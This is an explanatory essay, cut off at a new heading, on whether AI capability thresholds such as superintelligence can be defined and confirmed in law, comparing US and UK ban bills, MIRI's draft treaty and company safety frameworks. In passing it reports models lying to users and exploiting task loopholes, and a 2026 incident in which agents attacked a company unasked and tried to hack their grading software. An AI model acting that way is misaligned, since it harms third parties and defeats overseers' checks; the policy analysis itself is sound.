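# Transformative AI capability as a legal threshold: whether it can be defined, measured and confirmed

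## What a capability threshold event is and what a law would need from it

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability above which a rule applies. Governments and AI companies already use such thresholds to decide, for example, which models need extra testing. Several proposals made in the autumn of 2026 would attach much stricter measures to them. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

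A law of this type would bring certain powers into force when AI first reaches a specified capability, X. That first crossing is the threshold event, and the powers might include halting training or placing a laboratory under state control. The appeal is that nobody has to forecast a date. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe such thresholds as tripwires, which settle who acts and how without a prediction of when. They add that a state has to know well before the crossing who will act, and with what authority and resources. X therefore has to be something that officials can recognise when AI reaches it, and preferably somewhat earlier.

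### Four candidates for X

The broadest candidate is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a longer version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

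- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
- It could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver.

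Karnofsky called even the longer definition "far from precise". His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. A grantmaker can still use such definitions to choose what to fund, but a court could apply them only with difficulty, if at all.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would shift the measures of human progress,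 and only this level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what this paper calls "radically transformative", so a statute that used the word alone would leave open whether it meant change like that brought by electricity or by the industrial revolution.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and the definitions in use differ more than they seem to. One, which Karnofsky quoted from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system that beat people at nearly everything but failed badly at one ordinary task would meet OpenAI's definition but not Wikipedia's. People also disagree about whether the term refers to anything definite.

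The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The Sanders and Casar bills set a lower bar. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, they cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion does not require AI to exceed humans greatly or in virtually all fields, so it is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

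The last candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors, with varying degrees of human involvement. Amodei calls it "full" only when a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of his essay, reports that he thinks today's AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. The article also reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. Partial self-improvement is therefore already under way, and a legislature would have to say how much human involvement is too little.

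An official would need different evidence to confirm each of these. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes transformative AI, which refers to effects, from AGI and superintelligence, which refer to capabilities. Confirming transformative AI would mean studying the economy and the balance of power between states. Confirming AGI or superintelligence would mean comparing a system's results with people's, and choosing which people and which tasks to use. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, so the evidence would be mostly the company's own records of whether people or AI systems did the research.

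### The six parts of a trigger

None of these definitions would start anything by itself. A working legal trigger also needs a way to tell that the condition holds, someone to declare it, and an instruction about what follows. The clause below is invented, and far too short for a real statute, but it has all six parts:

> An AI system is treated as able to carry out frontier AI research without human help (*target condition*) once the National AI Testing Office (*confirming body*) publishes a finding that the share of a fixed set of month-long research projects the system completes unaided (*indicator*) has reached 50% (*cut-off*). No developer may then use the system to train another model (*consequence*) until the Office finds that people can reliably monitor its work (*end condition*).

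The target condition is what the legislature cares about, the indicator is what someone can measure, and the cut-off is the indicator value that activates the trigger. In public debate, people tend to treat the three as the same thing.

A current proposal shows the difference between an indicator and a cut-off. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text held out from its training, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. Those are readings of an indicator. A cut-off would be a specific lower number, with a reason for choosing it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which set out the company's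 wider position a week later, named neither a cut-off nor a confirming body.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's suggestion that developers commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This proposal includes a consequence and the outline of an end condition, but it lacks a number and an institution. Those are harder to supply because competitors have to accept both. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds already differ substantially, with "no reliable means to confirm whether one has been crossed".

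End conditions get less attention than they deserve. A power that begins at a threshold and has no stated end is permanent, whatever its drafters intended. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. A limit that ended only when OpenAI's milestone was met could last for years if research on monitoring stalled.

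### Thresholds that do other jobs

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "threshold", which covers three separate legal devices.

One of them determines who is regulated. Under the House version of the ban bill, rules would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the head of a new department would adjust each year. Crossing that threshold would not show whether a system is dangerous.

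Another requires a safeguard. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the precautions they will take when a model passes dangerous capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar, with risk tiers that developers define by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. OpenAI's November statement and companies' voluntary frameworks contain the same idea.

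A threshold event triggers exceptional measures. It differs from the other two kinds of threshold in how it affects a developer whose safeguards are already excellent. If the developer's model crosses a line that determines who is regulated, the developer starts filing reports. If the model crosses a safeguard line, the developer shows its safeguards and continues working. After a threshold event, the developer has to stop or take orders, however good its safeguards are. Some real rules fall between a safeguard line and a threshold event. In the voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development, which go beyond requiring better safeguards.

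All of these differ from a trigger based on harm that has already happened. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list several rules of that type. The European code sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's deadline is 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it can apply shortly before the harm occurs. The great advantage of an incident trigger is that officials can usually agree an incident has happened. But a dangerous capability can exist for months without an incident, and careless use of a weak model can cause one. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches to fire safety, and they are less interested in fire escapes than in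 building codes that keep fires from starting, which is the kind of preventive rule a capability threshold would be.

### False alarms, misses and lead time

Because the indicator only stands in for the target condition, a trigger can fire when the condition does not hold (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it does (a miss). The research projects in the invented clause could cause a false alarm if a model completed them because similar projects were in its training data. Perplexity could cause a miss. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. A trigger that relied on perplexity alone would therefore miss the gain.

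Lowering the cut-off at which a trigger fires reduces misses but adds false alarms. Let *p* be the probability, given the indicator's reading, that the target condition holds. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. Firing has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the trigger should fire at any probability above 10%. The formula is crude, and nobody has a trustworthy value for *M* when the harm is the loss of human control, but it shows that the cut-off should depend on what the law does when the trigger fires. If the law only delays one model by 60 days, a false alarm does little harm, which can justify a low cut-off. An indefinite halt across an industry would do far more harm if the alarm were false, so its supporters need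 either better evidence or a very large *M*.

A law also needs lead time, the interval between the trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a system acquires a dangerous capability on 1 March, the confirming body publishes its finding on 1 June, and the harm would occur on 1 July. Confirmation takes three months, which leaves one month of lead time for the law's requirements to take effect.

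A definition by effects fails here. AI satisfies Karnofsky's short definition only once it has brought about a transition, and part of his longer one depends on what people eventually credit as the cause. The industrial revolution took about a century, from the middle of the eighteenth to the middle of the nineteenth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that even technologies like electricity tend to raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions have arrived. Under their own criterion, transformative change is practically irreversible, so by the time an official could certify that it had occurred, it would be too late to prevent.

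Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this by defining each level by the *potential* to cause such change. That fixes the timing, but the confirming body would then have to forecast, and they accept that nobody can be certain beforehand what a given type of AI will do to society. They also accept that radical change might come without smaller changes first as a warning. A legislature that cares about effects will therefore have to choose some capability as its indicator and accept the indicator's errors. Karnofsky's criterion about jobs comes closest to a usable indicator, since it concerns what systems can do at a given cost, whether or not employers have replaced anyone yet.

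A capability trigger may not give much warning either. OpenAI has written that AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". If that is right, a trigger set at full recursive self-improvement might leave very little time to act, so the law would need to set it earlier, while people still do a good part of the work. Amodei's waiting period is an attempt to do this. It would apply to each new frontier model without anyone first having to establish that full recursive self-improvement had arrived.

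### Whether any law contains a threshold event

As of December 2026, probably no law creates an emergency power that begins when a model reaches a stated capability. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers China's rules and standards for generative AI, the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, and the California and New York laws. These describe assessments before release, safety frameworks and incident reports, but no such power. China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 comes closest, since it lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. However, the Chinese guidelines for responding to AI emergencies grade incidents by severity, so they depend on events rather than capabilities. The comparison does not cover every country's statutes, so it may have missed a law that creates such a power. A government could also use its general emergency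 powers against an AI company without any AI threshold in law.

In the United States, the ban bills remain proposals. Sanders intends to revive his when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but doubts that a strong one could get the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a presidential veto.

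There are four views on what should happen when AI reaches a capability threshold. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that goes beyond a threshold. OpenAI and Amodei would let development continue past a series of thresholds, with safeguards required at each. Others would let officials declare an emergency based on the evidence they have at the time, and a fourth group denies that there is any threshold event to find. The four groups disagree about whether anyone can define the threshold in advance and measure when it has been crossed, whose confirmation rivals would accept, and whether the right action would follow.

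## The case for a legal ban that starts at superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want the ban in force before superintelligence exists because, they argue, people could not regain control of an AI system above some level of capability if it acted against them. They also think a law is necessary, because a company that stops voluntarily leaves the work to its competitors.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a full version of this argument and a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

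### Why the line would have to come early

The argument starts with how developers make AI models. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour, and engineers do not know how to adjust those weights to give the model a particular goal. Developers have not solved much easier problems either. Users can still trick models into producing output that developers try to block, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

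There may also be little time to react. If AI systems took over AI research, they might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The MIRI draft therefore aims to stop development earlier, before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research.

Researchers have documented many cases of models lying and cheating, which is fairly good evidence that developers cannot reliably control what they train. The claim about recovery is a prediction. People noticed those failures and could still correct the models or switch them off, which is some reason to think that developers can keep learning as models improve. But those cases are little evidence about a system that could hide its failures or resist a shutdown, and nobody can get direct evidence about such a system without building it.

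Supporters of a ban do not need to be certain that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. On their view, a miss would be so much worse than a false alarm that the formula for setting a cut-off justifies a halt even at a low probability. The 10% figure comes from expert opinion, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. But someone who put the chance at 2% could still favour a ban. The disagreement is therefore as much about what would be lost in a halt, and whether a halt would work, as about the probability of catastrophe.

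Company leaders have voiced similar fears, but Scher and colleagues describe them as facing a collective action problem, in which each expects the others to continue. Some of their employees want the law to solve this problem. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the American bill. He thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

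There is a precedent for a legislature setting a limit before scientists can reach it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker recalled the Warnock committee's work on in vitro fertilisation. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could not yet keep embryos alive that long. But any laboratory can count 14 days and tell when it is approaching the limit, and a ban on superintelligence lacks a comparable measure.

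### What the four texts contain

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version a day later. Sanders has also called AI a national emergency, but the bill would impose a prohibition and create a new regulator.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, wrote it. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Its definition of superintelligence is almost identical to the one that Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes from the bill Sobel introduced.

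An earlier American bill uses the term "superintelligence" for planning. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in 2025 to set up a federal testing programme. The programme would give Congress test data on which to base regulation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the bill. Congress Docket's summary lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the bill's features of superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would prepare options for preventing or managing it, including possible nationalisation, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

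| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target condition** | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage UK security through its ability to defeat or evade the state | AI with superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomy, among other features | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
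| **Indicator** | For a temporary pause, 10²⁵ training operations; for superintelligence, none in the sponsors' summaries | "Material improvement" in precursor skills | For coverage by the programme, more than 10²⁶ training operations | Training operations: approval needed above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ |
| **Who decides** | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence; courts for penalties | The Home Secretary; courts for penalties | The Secretary of Energy, with Congress approving any new definition of advanced AI | A council that begins with the US and China, and a technical body |
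| **Penalty or consequence** | Up to 20 years in prison; companies can lose the right to operate | Up to life in prison; fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Options for preventing or managing superintelligence | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |
| **Status, December 2026** | In committee in both chambers | Before Parliament, without government support | Introduced in the Senate | A researchers' proposal |

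The numbers and tests in the two national bans apply to the size of a training run, or to skills that might lead to superintelligence, and not to superintelligence itself. Everyday usage will not define the term either, particularly in Washington. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. In those documents, the term may come to mean any AI.

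### The two halves of the American definition

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, their release referred to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the text reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

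The difference in wording is large enough to change whether a model counts as superintelligent. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the typical adult on 45, ties on 25 and loses on 30. It matches or exceeds the adult on 70 tasks, which most people would call a broad range, so it is superintelligent under the first wording. It is not superintelligent under the second, because it exceeds the adult on fewer than half.

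The later wording is better, but it still lets the evaluator choose the people and the tasks. If the model is compared with a specialist in each field, it might win on only five tasks. If the list is mostly coding and translation, the same model might win on 80. The earlier wording probably already describes the best current models, at least compared with a typical adult, and the later wording may too.

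If it does, the ban would immediately cover systems already in use when it took effect. Casar may not intend this, since he says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. The uncertainty also matters because the ban is a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would have a strong reason to ask a court to do so.

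The second half of the definition doesn't compare AI with people. It covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This is much closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but nobody could safely observe an AI doing it. An evaluator could test parts of the ability separately, such as by having a system attack a mock power grid or persuade volunteers to break a rule. Even a system that succeeded at each part might not be able to combine them against real opposition. A failed test would also be inconclusive, since the evaluator might have given the system poor tools or the system might have hidden what it could do.

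The British definition has the same difficulty and may also be too broad. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not require the system to act on its own, unlike an earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under the newer definition, a hacking tool that helped a gang evade the police and attack a power station could arguably count as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else.

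### The objection to definitions by outcome

A lawyer could object that any ban that depends on what the finished system can do would work only against systems that turned out to be less dangerous than the ban's supporters fear. Before a system exists, a prosecutor cannot prove that it would have been superintelligent. Once it exists, the prosecutor may be able to prove that it is, but by the supporters' own argument people may no longer be able to control it.

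One reply is that criminal law often punishes attempts. Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence, whether or not they succeed. Many AI companies have said publicly that they want to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, which would be useful evidence of intent. But a company could stop saying so. The clause therefore also covers recklessness, where a developer takes a substantial risk of building superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not.

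The more important reply is that a law can ban what comes before superintelligence. ControlAI's draft has three types of precursor:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs, beginning with computing power. Suppliers whom the Home Secretary designates must keep a register of who receives them, how much and for what purpose.
- *Skills* are abilities that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. The draft names cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers must take precautions against materially improving them.
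- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research, and bans work towards it outright.

None of these requires proof that superintelligence has arrived or would have arrived. The draft also makes recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence.

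The drawback is that the draft can make ordinary work criminal. Suppose a British security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. The same skill would work on networks without permission, so the draft counts it as a cyberattack capability. An improvement is "material" if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase, and a useful new product would presumably be one. On a plain reading, the company has then intentionally done something that the draft treats as facilitating superintelligence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and intending the work to produce benefits is no defence.

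The ban on automated AI research is more carefully drafted, since it specifies how much human involvement is too little. It applies where an AI system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could thus let AI write nearly all its code as long as people approved the plans. But there seems to be a loophole, because the draft's rules on precursor skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", while its rule on automated research has no such language. A company might therefore comply by having an employee approve every plan without reading it.

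The same rule would cover some research that supporters of a ban probably want. Under the draft, AI that designed new safety tests for other AI systems without a person approving each stage would be carrying out automated AI research.

Besides creating offences, the draft gives the Home Secretary a power that resembles a threshold event. The minister could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order, if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. The developer need not have broken any rule. The draft sets no cut-off for when this power applies, so its use would depend on the minister's assessment of the evidence.

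The American bill would also ban systems with what Casar described as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would forbid owning or funding such systems as well as building them.

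Deception is a poor choice for this list unless the bill limits it. Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users despite developers' efforts to stop them, so a ban on any system capable of deceiving people could cover today's chatbots. The sponsors say that existing AI can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research towards smarter AI. If they are right, some current systems already have precursor characteristics, and the ban would start with those systems rather than at superintelligence. Supporters may accept that, since the new department's duties would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, but they would then have to defend the bill as a restriction on present-day AI.

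### A limit on training instead of a test of ability

The MIRI draft gets round the problem of testing for superintelligence by limiting what developers need in order to build it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a capability. In outline, Scher and colleagues would have governments proceed as follows:

1. They locate existing AI chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity use and intelligence work, and bring them into facilities that inspectors can monitor. They also track new chips as factories produce them.
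2. Inspectors establish whether the chips in each facility are running existing models or training new ones.
3. Developers may train a model without approval if the run uses no more than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and accept monitoring. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
4. National laws prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

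The research ban is meant to keep the training limit from weakening. As researchers improve algorithms and data, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations that was safe one year might not be safe five years later. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous, so they set the limit low.

The MIRI draft's limit on training is very low. MIRI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid anyone to train either model again. The American ban bill would pause development only from 10²⁵ operations, about twice what gpt-oss-120B needed, and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme starts at 10²⁶. People could keep using existing AI under the MIRI draft, but MIRI acknowledges that the world would forgo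 the benefits of more capable systems.

The lower limit would affect many more people. A chip that carried out 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half the top speed of an Nvidia B200 for 8-bit arithmetic, would reach 10²² operations in 58 days. A university group that ran one such chip for two months would therefore be close to needing international approval. A hundred such chips would reach the absolute limit in the same time. Unless the agreement made an exception, that limit would apply to a weather-prediction model as well as a general-purpose one.

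The draft also cannot entirely avoid judgments about outcomes. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run, but they have no comparable measure of whether research "advances toward artificial superintelligence." A more efficient training method would make both a hospital's diagnostic model and a dangerous model cheaper. Governments would need a list of forbidden topics, and officials would have to keep revising it as the science changed. The MIRI team says it intends to restrict only a narrow range of research. But general improvements in training, which are among the most useful things AI researchers produce, are also what would most weaken the training limit.

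The American bill's temporary pause has the same type of drawback. According to The Standard, nobody could train or modify a covered system during the pause, or fine-tune one by training it further for a particular use. A company that wanted to adapt a large model for legal work would have to wait until the new department was fully staffed and had its rules in place.

The proposals also differ in how long the restrictions would last. The American ban on superintelligence is permanent. The MIRI draft would postpone superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, possibly for decades. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a prohibition that ends only with "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes their appeal in a separate bill on data centres, the *AI Data Center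 Moratorium*. Somebody would have to decide when such a consensus existed.

### What one country's ban could achieve

A national ban does not stop developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement in other countries might hold for a couple of years. The British draft applies only to activity in the United Kingdom, including work there directed from abroad, so it would not cover a system that an American company built wholly in the United States.

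ControlAI accepts this. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition "as a first step toward an international agreement" and would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban with inspections. Sobel wants Britain to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies for the same purpose, and says that over 125 parliamentarians recognise superintelligence as a security threat. The American bill includes a similar duty to negotiate. Casar has acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

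Neither the British nor the US government supports such a ban. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that British ministers would not support Sobel's bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. In the United States, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes a hearing for the Sanders and Casar bill more likely. But Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it.

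Some people who share the supporters' fears want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", and Amodei rejects a ban altogether. Steinhauser wants the United States and China to reach an enforceable agreement that each can verify. A ban would need such an agreement too, since the MIRI draft depends on American and Chinese inspectors being able to confirm that the other side has stopped.

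## The case for successive thresholds tied to safeguards

A legislature could instead set many smaller thresholds and let developers cross each one once they have suitable safeguards. The voluntary safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already take roughly this form. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal to hold the whole industry to something similar.

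### If a model can do X, then Y must be in place

These policies are conditional promises that if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place. Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, called these promises if-then commitments in a September 2024 paper. In one of his examples, X is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is preventing ordinary users from easily getting that help. Testers can estimate whether a model has this ability by giving volunteers harmless tasks of similar difficulty, without having to decide whether the model is superintelligent.

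Sixteen AI companies accepted this principle at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

Nobody knows what safeguards a superintelligent system would need. The MIRI researchers, who support a ban, see that as a reason to stop well short of building one. Supporters of thresholds also accept that nobody knows, but they think people can work out roughly what safeguards the next model needs, and that the answer will help with the model after that.

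Suppose a developer decides that any model able to finish a day's programming unaided needs a second system to check its commands. Once the model is in use, the developer finds that the checker misses one forbidden command in ten. It can fix the checker before it builds a model that works unaided for a week. If the only threshold were superintelligence, the checker would first be tested in real use on the most dangerous system. Unlike a permanent ban, a threshold that names the required safeguard also gives the developer a commercial reason to build it, because the developer can proceed as soon as the safeguard works.

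Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends starting with rough commitments. Regulators who act too early may write bad rules, but the research needed to support good ones could easily take decades. He therefore wants companies to treat a commitment like an early version of a product, which they release, find fault with and improve. He suggests that critics should worry less about how rigorous a framework is than about how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually settles the questions it has listed as open.

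This approach depends on having models that people can learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying those models for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that people can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

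The approach also depends on failures that people notice and survive. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, so developers could learn from the episode. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Making corrections between thresholds is a good plan if dangerous failures get gradually worse, but it won't work for the hardest problems if, as supporters of a ban expect, those appear only once people can no longer recover from them.

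Karnofsky's argument also does not apply directly to law. A company can publish a vague commitment and rewrite it in six months, but a developer facing penalties is entitled to know the rule. To deal with this, a legislature could fix the procedure in the statute and leave an agency to set and revise the thresholds, as Amodei now proposes.

### How three companies define AI that automates AI research

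The thresholds closest to transformative AI in these policies concern AI research itself. The table gives them as they stood in 2025 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
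| **Lower threshold** | AI that can do all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic | AI that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates |
| **Upper threshold** | Two years of progress in one year, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
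| **What the company owes** | Stronger protection against theft of the weights, and a written case that it has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals | Stronger security at the lower threshold; at the upper one, a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger protection against theft of the weights, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

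Some of these thresholds are based on whose work the AI can do, and others on how much faster research has become. A company could therefore cross one and be far from another. If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, it would pass Anthropic's upper threshold and probably Google's lower one, but not OpenAI's speed threshold, which requires progress five times as fast.

One company's most serious threshold may already be close while another's remains some way off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's upper threshold of 2025 described a doubling in the rate of progress. The comparison is loose, because METR's baseline is progress without AI's help and Anthropic's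 was the average for 2018 to 2024.

The measures of speed are also a weak basis for a law because they show that research has accelerated only after it has happened. For this reason, OpenAI classes its own measure as a lagging indicator in its framework. The measures of work could give more warning, but they refer to jobs inside particular companies. An official applying Google's upper threshold to another developer would first have to decide which teams were comparable.

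Of these, OpenAI's upper threshold is closest to a threshold event, because crossing it stops development. But the halt ends once OpenAI has worked out what safeguards it needs, so OpenAI decides both when the halt begins and when it ends.

### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed on 30 November

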